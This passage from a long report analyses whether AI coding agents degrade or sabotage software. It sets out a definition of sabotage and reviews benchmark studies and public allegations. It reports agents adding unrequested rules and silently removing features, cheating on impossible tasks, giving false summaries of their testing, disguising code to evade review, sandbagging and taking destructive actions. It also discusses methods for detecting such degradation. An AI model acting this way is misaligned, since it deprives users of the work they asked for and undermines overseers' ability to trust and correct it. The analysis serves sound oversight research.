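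Their other claim, that code which passes its tests is no harder to build on, rests on the last two rows of the table. Those rows cover only the cases in which the agent had succeeded so far, and these were much easier than the rest. Agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the others. Because the tasks were easier, these are also the cases in which an agent is least likely to write awkward code.

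The +2.7 also comes from the stricter measure, which includes the earlier tests. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with a confidence interval of −3.8 to +1.6, which is consistent with a real drop of two or three points.

Dividing the cases by test results could even hide the harm done by awkward code. Suppose the agent's first change is correct but badly structured, and the bad structure leads the agent to break something during the second task. The third task then starts with a failing test, and the whole loss appears in the table under inherited failures, although the code's structure caused it.

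Pan and colleagues describe a case in which code that passed its tests caused failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library, parse_crontab, work with Python 3. The developer defined two missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. In the third, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because other parts of the file now needed those names. This is technical debt, but the example is slightly odd because the code that needed the names came from the project's later commits, and according to the paper, the episodes leave such commits out.

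SWE-Maintain's programs are also small. The median project has 1,744 lines of code, compared with an average of 438,000 in SWE-bench. An agent can read all of a program that size, so scattered or repetitive code matters little. Each episode has three tasks, so the first change can hinder only two later ones. In SlopCodeBench, code quality kept getting worse over longer sequences. The lack of measurable harm after one or two small changes to a small program is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dozens of changes to a large one.

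### Where the two paired studies differ

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain found almost the same overall drop in performance, about 5 points in CodeThread and 5.6 in SWE-Maintain. In both, the usual measures of code quality did not predict when agent code would cause trouble. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none was clearly linked to failure on the next task. But they had only 36 such failures to analyze, so they could have missed a fairly strong link.

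The studies disagree about code that passes its tests. Patel and colleagues included only agent code that passed all the existing tests, and agents still lost five points on it. In SWE-Maintain's closest equivalent, they gained 2.7. There are several possible reasons:

- CodeThread's follow-up task always concerns the functions that the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of later tasks change even a file that an earlier patch changed. But this overlap may not be the explanation, because SWE-Maintain's agents were more likely to benefit from their own code when it had already reached the functions that the next task needed.
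- CodeThread uses much larger projects, where an unnoticed difference in behavior can affect more of the program. The existing tests may also miss more of these differences.
- CodeThread's tasks come from well-known benchmarks, so the models are more likely to remember the human solutions.
- The two studies have no models in common. CodeThread's are older, and neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

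Untested behavior seems the most promising explanation, because it would partly reconcile the results. A changed error message counts as an inherited failure if a test covers it, and otherwise as a hidden problem with agent code. With more thorough tests, some of CodeThread's starting code would have failed, and the researchers would have excluded it. But the judge model traced only 54 failures to such differences, too few to explain the whole disagreement.

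*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on unfinished work. It collects 198 states in which an agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. A second agent gets the original request and the faulty code, but no indication of what is wrong. The request still covers the unfinished part, so repairing it is clearly the second agent's job, which removes one of the ambiguities in SWE-Maintain.

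Neither paired study tested people working on agent-written code. Patel and colleagues left this out because it would have meant recruiting many developers. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) partly fills the gap with an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a website. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot but had to write or adapt the code themselves. All of them then extended their website without the agent. Agent users extended their code more successfully, but only because more of it worked in the first place. They did worse than chatbot users whose first version was equally accurate, which the researchers attribute to weaker understanding of the code. An agent that starts every task in a fresh session has no such understanding to lose, so its results on agent-written code may not apply to people who take over from it.

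## Sabotage, error, shortcuts and overcaution

The bugs that agents carried into their later tasks in SWE-Maintain look like ordinary mistakes, but no one could tell from the scores whether any were deliberate. Calling a bug sabotage is a claim about why the agent introduced it, so the word needs a definition that people can apply to real cases.

An agent sabotages its work if three conditions hold:

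1. It hands over worse work than it would have produced by trying honestly.
2. It does this on purpose, meaning that the worse result is what it is after and not a side effect that it puts up with.
3. It is acting against what the people who gave it the job asked for.

The sabotage is hidden if the agent also conceals it, either by misdescribing its work or by keeping quiet about something it knows those people would object to.

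The first condition compares an agent with itself, so a weak agent that writes poor code is not a saboteur. The third excludes experiments in which researchers tell an agent to plant a bug, because the agent is then following instructions. Such experiments measure an agent's ability to sabotage code rather than its willingness to do so. An open refusal is not sabotage either, because the agent delivers no spoiled work and the user can seek help elsewhere.

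The second condition is the hardest to apply. It helps to imagine offering the agent a correct solution that takes it no extra work. An agent that had made a mistake or taken a shortcut would accept the solution, while a saboteur would refuse it or accept it and then spoil it.

### One patch, seven explanations

Suppose the bicycle shop asks for weekend hires, and the agent deletes the 24-hour rule but leaves the "add 24" line in place, so a 50-hour hire costs €8 instead of €200. The same patch could have come about in at least seven ways:

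| Explanation | What happened | Did the agent want a worse result? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | It never thought about hires longer than a day | No |
| Shortcut | The tests it could run included no hire that long, so it stopped when they passed | No, it wanted to be finished |
| Unrequested initiative | It took a manager's remark about "free weekends" as a decision, and left the calculation alone because it already ignores whole days | No, it thought it was helping |
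| Overcaution | Earlier in the job it had made itself a rule not to touch prices, and it kept to the rule | Depends on what it knew |
| Developer's limit | The company that made the model had wrongly classed the request as forbidden and weakened the answer | No, but the company did |
| Deliberate underperformance | It knew how to fix the calculation and held back to seem less capable | Yes |
| Sabotage | It wanted the shop to lose money | Yes |

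Deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call sandbagging, overlaps with sabotage. The shop expects the agent's full effort, so holding back meets all three conditions for sabotage. The separate name is still useful because researchers mostly look for sandbagging in tests of dangerous skills, as Anthropic did for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Holding back in such a test distorts the measurement rather than damaging a program.

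Honest error is the natural first guess for most bad patches, since even very capable models have lapses of judgment. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks and saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which metrics to focus on. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the newer Mythos 5.2 during a biology exercise, according to a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An agent that spends a week improving the wrong metric can leave a project looking as if it had been deliberately sabotaged.

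### Shortcuts

An agent that takes a shortcut is trying to pass a check, and the poor result is a side effect. Training can encourage shortcuts when developers reward models for passing automatic checks, because a model that passes without doing the work gets the same reward as one that did the work. AI researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, lists some of the ways the model cheated on its tasks, such as silently reinterpreting problems, making up input data, and citing sources it had not consulted. But Anthropic saw no clear case of deceptive or surprising actions unrelated to the task at hand.

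Impossible tasks are a convenient way to measure cheating, because an agent can't succeed at one honestly. These are the shares of attempts in which two Claude models cheated, with and without an instruction not to:

| Task | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, told not to | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, told not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% | 24.0% | 31.6% |

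The instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating by about half on the coding problems and by more on the others, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on those other problems when told not to. Both models are now several releases old. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report in December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. None of these rates carries over directly to everyday maintenance, where most requests have an honest solution.

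Agents also differ in how truthfully they describe their code. The agency Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 system card, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest in Anthropic's test, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Even at the lower rate, about one in 22, dishonest summaries would accumulate over a long maintenance job.

A false summary is not necessarily sabotage, even though it conceals something. Among the shortcomings of Mythos 5, Anthropic lists a case in which the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The second case is alarming because the model tried to evade a safety check, but an agent could do this just to finish sooner, with code it believed to be good.

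An agent can also know that an action is wrong without committing sabotage. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicates it is aware of transgressing. If such an agent deleted the shop's customer records to make a test pass, it could do more damage than most sabotage. The deletion would still fail the second condition, because the agent's goal was to make the test pass and it would have accepted a harmless way to do so.

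### The Fable 5 safeguards

The clearest recent case of deliberately weakened work came from a developer's policy. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage from the model's system card describing new limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not be notified. When a request involved hacking or biology, a weaker model took over and the user saw a notice.

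*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

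The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible. It revised the system card on June 11. A flagged request now goes to an Opus model, and Anthropic's apps show the user which model answered. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new version.

Under the original policy, Anthropic deliberately gave users worse answers, against their requests and without notice. This meets all four conditions, except that the intent was Anthropic's rather than the agent's. "Secret sabotage" is therefore a fair name for what the company did to those users, but the episode isn't evidence that Claude is inclined to sabotage anything. The sabotage was still concealed after the policy was published, because users couldn't tell which answers the safeguards had weakened.

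Even open limits can mislead people who test agents. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded a switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. A tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. In a sequential benchmark the confusion could last, because a bug introduced by Opus 4.8 would stay in the code that Fable 5 had to build on.

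For Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic applied the limits during training and announced them at launch. It held back a few research skills, including designing language-model architectures and tuning low-level code for AI chips, so that the model performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in those areas. A model that lacks a skill can try honestly and still do poorly, so weak results in those areas are not sabotage by the model, though they would look much the same to a suspicious user.

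### The allegations of November 2026

On November 24, two weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, the startup founder Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models would "sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for AI research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes how the complaint spread. Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage that passed Claude's work to rival models. He added that Claude would admit to "a mistake" but never explain it.

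KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that another developer, known as Astropulse, offered as proof a comparison of two models, one trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision and the other for only 4,000 by Google's Gemini Neon. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it claimed to find "active decisions" to slow down his tools. One run by each agent can't separate sabotage from a bad choice of settings. The audit doesn't help much either, because Gemini could see that code was slow but, as with the shop's €8 bill, couldn't see why.

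The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company called Keeper AI. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone, and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He published extracts from the company's Claude and Slack logs. Pearl writes that, if his description is accurate, the agent made itself a rule that conflicted with what Keeper's staff had asked for. It seemed to agree to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal. Some readers objected to the product itself, and an agent might have good reasons to decline to build it, but that doesn't settle whether the agent was honest with the people it was working for.

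Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He wrote that Claude makes mistakes, which other agents may find, and that Anthropic does not weaken answers about AI research while a model is in use. He thought some of the reports looked like overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks, and advised users to ask Claude to review those rules and remove them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's report, Arbus added that Anthropic had seen the same behavior in models without the new training limits, which, if true, means the limits can't be its only cause.

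Even if Arbus's denial about the training is entirely true, Claude could still have sabotaged Keeper's product, because a model can pick up a tendency that nobody meant to train into it.

Overcaution also describes the agent's motive, and it could lead to either an honest mistake or sabotage. Late in a long job, the agent may have mistaken its own rule for one of Keeper's. That would be an error, and the agent would have restored the policy as soon as someone pointed it out. Or it may have remembered that Keeper wanted the policy, removed it because it disapproved, and said nothing. In that case it intended the loss of the feature, and the removal would be hidden sabotage even if the rule was decent, because the agent could have refused openly. The logs as Pearl describes them fit both accounts.

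### Initiative that looks like sabotage

The day before Arbus's reply became widely known, the software developer Drew Breunig published a different explanation in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026). Breunig writes that because people dislike agents that keep stopping to ask questions, developers have built models that fill gaps in their instructions themselves, using what they find in the code and what was usual in their training. These models make many such choices and produce more work than anyone can review. Users who later agree with a choice call it initiative, but those who disagree may see incompetence or sabotage.

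Breunig had run into this in his own experiments. He would make an offhand remark or note a question for later, and Claude would silently change many variables in the next run. He then had to find the changes and rerun the experiment. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. He had seen similar behavior from GPT and GLM models, and even from models with their guardrails removed.

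This is better evidence than an argument about human psychology. If a clearer instruction fixes the work, the agent was probably trying to follow instructions. If rival companies' models make the same unwanted changes, a plot by Anthropic to hold back competitors is a poor explanation. But the evidence is still one person's experience, and it fits Schirano's complaint better than Keeper's, because Keeper's staff had apparently asked for the race policy explicitly, so the agent was not filling a gap in its instructions.

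Breunig also argues that a model's apology proves nothing, because models almost always apologize to an annoyed user, even after making a good choice. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after excellent work. Claude's admission of "a mistake" to Schirano would be expected whether it had sabotaged the work, made an ordinary error or done nothing wrong. Asking a model why it did something can still reveal a forgotten instruction from hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can check in the record.

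An agent can also disappoint by doing too little. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card as reporting that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the figure could matter to Fable users too. However, the figure is second-hand, and the quitting rate alone is consistent with several rows of the table above. The model may have wrongly judged an experiment unnecessary, saved itself effort, lacked one of the skills that Anthropic held back, or underperformed on purpose.

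To narrow this down, it would help to know whether the model openly said it had run nothing, because then it hid nothing from the user. It would also help to know how often it quits equally hard research outside the restricted areas. If it quits about as often there, the training limits are unlikely to be the cause. The 63% can't serve as an estimate for maintenance, where an agent usually has a request and some tests to work from.

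### What could count as evidence of intent

The best starting point is a full trace, which records everything an agent read, wrote and ran, along with any reasoning text it produced. When Breunig wrote, three days after Schirano's post, he had seen screenshots and hearsay but no full traces or repeatable experiments. A trace from the bicycle shop might show the agent working out that a 50-hour hire would cost €8, submitting the patch anyway and telling the shop that everything worked. That would rule out honest error. The trace might also show the manager's remark about free weekends, which a screenshot of the patch would leave out.

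Traces are better at showing what an agent knew than what it intended, and they can fail to show even what it knew. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded but doesn't always say so, and that its reasoning text is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that don't appear in the text, but a customer like Keeper doesn't have that access.

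Stated reasons can be wrong as well as incomplete. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a security test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unrelated to the test. They put the model in simulated versions of the situation and questioned it about what it was permitted to do. It often argued, invalidly, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Because its answers conflicted with its behavior, neither its reasoning nor an interview afterward could be taken as a reliable account of its motives.

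Their method of rerunning the situation is still more useful than questioning alone. If the shop's agent leaves the €8 bug in one run out of 50, it looks like a slip. If it leaves the bug in 45, something about the model, the code or the instructions is producing it, and researchers can change these one at a time. Adding the sentence "weekend hires cost the normal hourly rate" would remove any misunderstanding that weekend hires are free, and deleting the agent's notes to itself would remove any rule it had made up. If the bug still appeared after both changes, it would need another explanation, which would not necessarily be sabotage.

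Reruns can also mislead, because an agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, internal signs of treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the models' behavior. If a suspicious act never recurs in reruns, it may have been a slip, or the agent may have behaved better in the reruns because it suspected a test.

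Researchers could also test whether the quality of an agent's work depends on who benefits from it. They could give the agent the same billing program and request many times, telling it in half the runs that the customer is a bicycle shop and in the other half that it is a competitor of the agent's developer. Carelessness should not depend on the customer's name. If the agent left the bug in 5% of runs for the shop and 20% for the competitor, with enough runs to rule out chance, honest error could not explain the difference. This would test Schirano's accusation much more fairly than comparing Claude with Gemini, since both halves would use the same model with the same skills.

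A difference would still not prove that the agent was a saboteur. A hidden safeguard like the one in the first version of Fable 5 could cause it, and so could an agent applying its own extra rules to certain customers. Equal results would not rule out sabotage either, because the agent might be sabotaging everyone's work at the same rate.

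## How a subtle degradation could be detected

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent starts to introduce a few more faults each month than it used to. To show that this was sabotage, the programmers would have to notice that quality had fallen, find the changes responsible, and establish that the agent had made them on purpose. They could succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the next. Programmers often know that a program has become slower without knowing which change slowed it. They can easily trace the €8 weekend bill to a single line, but there are at least seven possible explanations for that line.

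### How many changes a comparison needs

Suppose an agent normally causes a regression in 5% of its changes, and the programmers suspect that the rate has risen to 10%. They compare 100 changes from before the suspected rise with 100 from after it, and find 5 regressions in the first group and 10 in the second. This is weak evidence of a rise, because an agent with a steady rate of 7.5% would produce a gap of five or more in over a fifth of such comparisons by chance.

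Luck matters less in a larger sample. To decide how large, statisticians first choose how often they are willing to be wrong. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing a real change (the power). If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with an average of $\bar p$, the number of changes needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

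This is the formula from Fleiss's 1981 textbook that the *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator* uses. It gives these results:

| Normal regression rate | Raised rate | Changes needed in each group | Extra regressions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 22 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,750 | 148 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,160 | 82 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 | 23 |

The number of changes needed depends most on the size of the difference, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 19 times as many changes as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, which is five times as large.

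In the last three rows the agent does the same amount of harm, one extra regression per 100 changes. If its normal regression rate were 10%, it could cause about 148 extra regressions before the comparison was large enough to detect them, but only 23 if the normal rate were 1%. Deliberate harm would therefore be detected sooner in an agent that makes fewer honest mistakes. Agents in FeatureArc broke older behavior in 5.5% to 20.5% of runs, so deliberate regressions would currently be mixed in with many accidental ones.

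Small teams are at a disadvantage because they take longer to produce 8,160 pull requests. At the company that doubled its output with AI, each developer averaged about 44 a month. At that pace, one developer would need more than 15 years, while 800 developers would need about a week.

The two groups also have to be comparable. If the shop's requests became harder in the spring, even an honest agent would cause more regressions then. The safest design is to send each new request at random to either the suspect agent or a trusted one. The formula assumes that somebody catches every regression. If the shop's tests catch only half of them, the programmers will see rates of 2.5% and 5% instead of 5% and 10%, and will need about 910 changes in each group instead of 435. If the agent introduces only faults that the tests can't catch, the programmers won't detect the degradation this way, however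 many changes they compare.

### Watching a rate over time

The shop's programmers probably won't know when to make the comparison, so they need to monitor the rate continuously. Factories and hospitals do this with control charts, which plot a rate over time and mark its normal range. *The I′-chart* describes the aim as separating "common cause" variation, the ordinary ups and downs of a stable process, from "special cause" variation, which has a particular cause that someone can look for.

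The University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* describes a simple chart with limits at $p \pm 3\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the normal rate and $n$ is the number of cases in each period. For an agent that makes 200 changes a month and normally has a 5% regression rate, the upper limit is 9.6%, so 19 regressions in a month would not raise an alarm, but 20 would. If the rate never changed, there would be a false alarm about once in 30 years. If the rate doubled to 10%, each month would have a slightly better than even chance of raising an alarm. But if it rose only to 6%, an alarm would take more than four years on average, because the chart treats each month separately and does not combine small increases across months.

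A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total across changes. To detect a rise in the regression rate from 5% to 10%, it adds $\ln(0.10/0.05)$, or 0.69 points, for each regression and subtracts 0.054 points for each clean change, but the total never drops below zero. About 13 clean changes cancel out one regression. At a 5% rate there are 19 clean changes for every regression, so the total keeps returning to zero, whereas at 10% there are only nine, so it climbs until it crosses an alarm limit.

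Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied a CUSUM chart to the records of a maternity unit in Bristol. They looked for a rise in the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. For first-time mothers, this share had been 0.60%. The chart raised an alarm after 755 births, seven of them with this outcome, and another after a further 632 births, with six. On average, the chart would take 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds and would give a false alarm every 1,730 births. The unit had 1,966 births to first-time mothers in the year studied, so about one false alarm could be expected even if nothing had changed, and two alarms are weak evidence of a rise. A higher alarm limit would have cut false alarms to one in 4,420 births, but detecting a real rise would then have taken 1,300 births on average.

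Sibanda and Sibanda stress that an alarm shows that a rate has changed but not why, and that the first step should be to check the data. An agent's regression rate could rise because of a new model version, harder requests, or better tests that catch faults the old ones missed. If an agent has sabotaged the work since its first day, its normal rate already includes the sabotage, so the rate might stay flat and only a comparison with another agent can show the problem.

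### Defects too rare to move an average

A regression rate gives a misspelled button the same weight as a leak of every customer's card number. An agent that wanted to do serious harm might need only one bad change among thousands of good ones, and that change would not visibly affect the rate.

Suppose experts audit 300 randomly chosen changes and find no serious defects. If a share $p$ of all changes had a serious defect, the chance of 300 clean audits would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the experts can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of changes have a serious defect. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3 divided by the number of audits.

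That bound offers little reassurance if one change in 10,000 contains a backdoor. The chance that 300 audits would include such a change is $1 - 0.9999^{300}$, or about 3%. For a 95% chance, the experts would have to audit about 30,000 changes.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on the side effects of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when they report finding none. The same question applies to audits that find no defects. If the experts notice only half of the defects in the code they audit, 300 clean audits support an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%, and the chance of catching the backdoor falls to 1.5%.

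Auditing the riskiest changes can work better than auditing a random sample. If 200 of the 10,000 changes affect payments or logins and the backdoor is one of them, an audit of all 200 will include it, whereas a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it. Targeting the audit this way works only if the auditors guess correctly where a saboteur would hide the defect.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

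One way to estimate how many defects reviewers overlooked is to plant some in the program before the review, a method Harlan Mills developed in 1972. Suppose someone plants 40 defects, and the reviewers find 28 of them along with 14 real ones. They found 70% of the planted defects. If they also found 70% of the real ones, the program originally had $14/0.7$, or 20, real defects, and about 6 remain.

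Even if the method is sound, this estimate is rough. With only 40 planted defects, the reviewers' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, which would leave between 3 and 12 real defects undetected.

A bigger problem is that real defects may be harder to find than planted ones. If the reviewers catch 70% of the planted defects but only 35% of the real ones, then 26 real defects remain instead of 6. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, explain why this is likely. People tend to plant simple errors and leave out some kinds that occur naturally. In earlier research they cite, planted errors gave good estimates of the number of remaining easy errors, but not of difficult ones.

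The detection rate depends heavily on which errors are planted. In an earlier experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people looked for 15 planted errors in a spreadsheet. They found 58% of the errors where a formula left out a variable, but only 2% of those involving a year-2000 date problem. Someone who planted only missing-variable errors would have greatly overestimated how many date problems people find.

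Aurigemma and Panko used real student mistakes in their test. Two automatic checkers were almost useless on them, although the best of several other checkers had flagged 84% of planted errors in another study. Human inspectors did about as well as in experiments with planted errors, so results from planted errors sometimes carry over to real ones.

Planting defects to estimate how many reviewers miss works particularly badly for sabotage, because a saboteur will pick defects that reviewers are unlikely to notice. Planting defects that have already escaped review elsewhere would be better, but the estimate would still cover only accidental defects.

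Reviewers can also compare their findings to estimate how many defects they missed, without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects, so the second list probably contains half of all defects, which makes a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), this method, called capture-recapture, needs at least four reviewers for reasonable results.

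Estimating the number of remaining defects this way also requires reviewers who miss different defects. Two copies of the same AI model tend to find and miss the same ones, so their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

### How many defects code review finds

All of these methods depend on how well reviewers recognize defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) gives the classic figure for human reviewers, from Fagan's 1976 study of formal inspections. Aurigemma and Panko report more typical averages from later research.

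The best evidence on AI reviewers comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026). In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, they traced 1,000 bugs in open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them. They then gave each pull request to an AI reviewer, without mentioning that it contained a bug, and checked whether the reviewer's first five comments identified the bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

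| Reviewer | Defects in the count | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Formal inspection, 1976 | All known defects in a released product | 82% |
| One software engineer | Errors in the code | 40% to 60% |
| A team, one round of inspection | Errors in the code | 60% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Yang and colleagues) | Bugs that human reviewers caught before merging | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Yang and colleagues) | Bugs that people found after merging | 64.2% |
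| GPT-5-mini (Yang and colleagues) | Bugs that people found after merging | 33.4% |
| GPT-5-mini (Pereira and colleagues) | Bugs that people found after merging | 33.7% |
| Gemini Code Assist (Pereira and colleagues) | Bugs that people found after merging | 8.1% |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that even the best AI reviewers find only about a third of known defects, but the nine systems they tested didn't include the strongest models. The two rows for GPT-5-mini are nearly identical, which suggests that the benchmarks are about equally hard and that Claude Opus 5 is a much better reviewer. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) reported that several review tools caught about 40% of the issues in its own set. Progress has been fast. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the overall detection rate rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Opus 5, released five months later.

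Yang and colleagues also write that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. The human rate is 50% by design, since half of the bugs were included in the benchmark because a human reviewer had caught them. The combined figure is that 50% plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught. Nobody had people review the same pull requests under the same conditions, so these figures are less informative than they look.

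The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% when they moved from open-source bugs to 800 bugs from a large company's private code. One reason is that a reviewer could recognize 46.1% of the open-source bugs from the changed lines alone, but only 22.8% of the company's. The rest required knowledge of other files or of how the program behaves when it runs, and the AI reviewers spent only 8% of their steps executing code. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

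These rates are for accidental bugs that somebody eventually found, so the rates for a defect designed to escape notice would probably be lower. A saboteur would also write the change's comments and description. In one case from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because the comment and the description both described it as working as intended. In a case from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the standard for the rest of the file. Both bugs were accidental, but a saboteur could mislead a reviewer in the same way. One precaution would be to remove the agent's comments and description before review and give the reviewer the shop's original request instead.

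### Finding the change responsible

Once the programmers know that something is wrong, they can often use bisection to find the change that caused it. Suppose the billing program worked 1,000 changes ago and fails now. They test the version in the middle to see whether the fault came before or after it, which rules out half the changes. Repeating this on the remaining half narrows 1,000 changes down to one within ten tests, and the version-control program Git can run the search automatically.

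One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If the test is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all ten results are right is 60%. Running the test three times at each step and taking the majority result raises that chance to 93%.

Bisection finds the change where the fault first appeared, which may not be the one to blame. In the bicycle shop, bisecting with a test for a 50-hour hire would lead to the change that removed the 24-hour rule. The "add 24" line could be hundreds of changes older, and a different agent may have written it. A patient saboteur could also spread a defect over several changes that are each harmless alone.

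Once a bug has been fixed, programmers can quickly look for its origin by using Git to find which earlier change last touched the lines that the fix altered. Yang and colleagues built part of their benchmark this way and found the method noisy, because it can pick out a change that only tidied a line already containing the bug. They kept the 1,168 most promising matches and had a model check whether each earlier change had really introduced the bug, and only 736 (63%) passed.

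Bisection needs a test that distinguishes right results from wrong ones, but for a complicated program nobody may know the right result. Aurigemma and Panko remark that the only way to get correct answers for a complex spreadsheet may be to build another one. The shop could have a second agent, preferably from another company, write its own billing program from the same price rules. It could then run a million made-up hires through both programs and examine every hire where the prices differ, which programmers call differential testing. This would reveal a 50-hour hire that costs €8 in one program and €200 in the other, even if nobody had thought to test weekends.

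Writing a second program takes a lot of work, and the two may contain the same mistake if the rules are ambiguous or the agents tend to make similar errors. Comparing the program's output before and after each change takes less work. If an agent was only asked to tidy the code, every bill should stay the same. Neither method would reveal a backdoor that opens only for a secret password, since a million random inputs would almost certainly not include the password.

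### The xz Utils backdoor

Performance measurements can expose hidden code even when a program's output is correct, because the extra work takes time. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered a backdoor this way in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. The backdoor affected SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Two releases contained it, one from late February 2024 and one from March 9, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

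Freund wasn't looking for an attack when he noticed odd symptoms over several weeks on computers running Debian, a version of Linux. In his March 29 report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he describes logins that used too much processor time and errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new version of xz installed, up from 0.299 seconds.

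The backdoor became active only under certain conditions, which helped Freund study it. With one setting in place it stayed off, and the SSH program started in about 0.01 seconds instead of 0.5. He recorded the processor's path through the program with the backdoor on and off, and looked for where the two paths diverged. The extra time went on code that searched memory for the functions the backdoor needed to take over. One of these was a function that SSH uses to check login keys, which the backdoor replaced with its own code.

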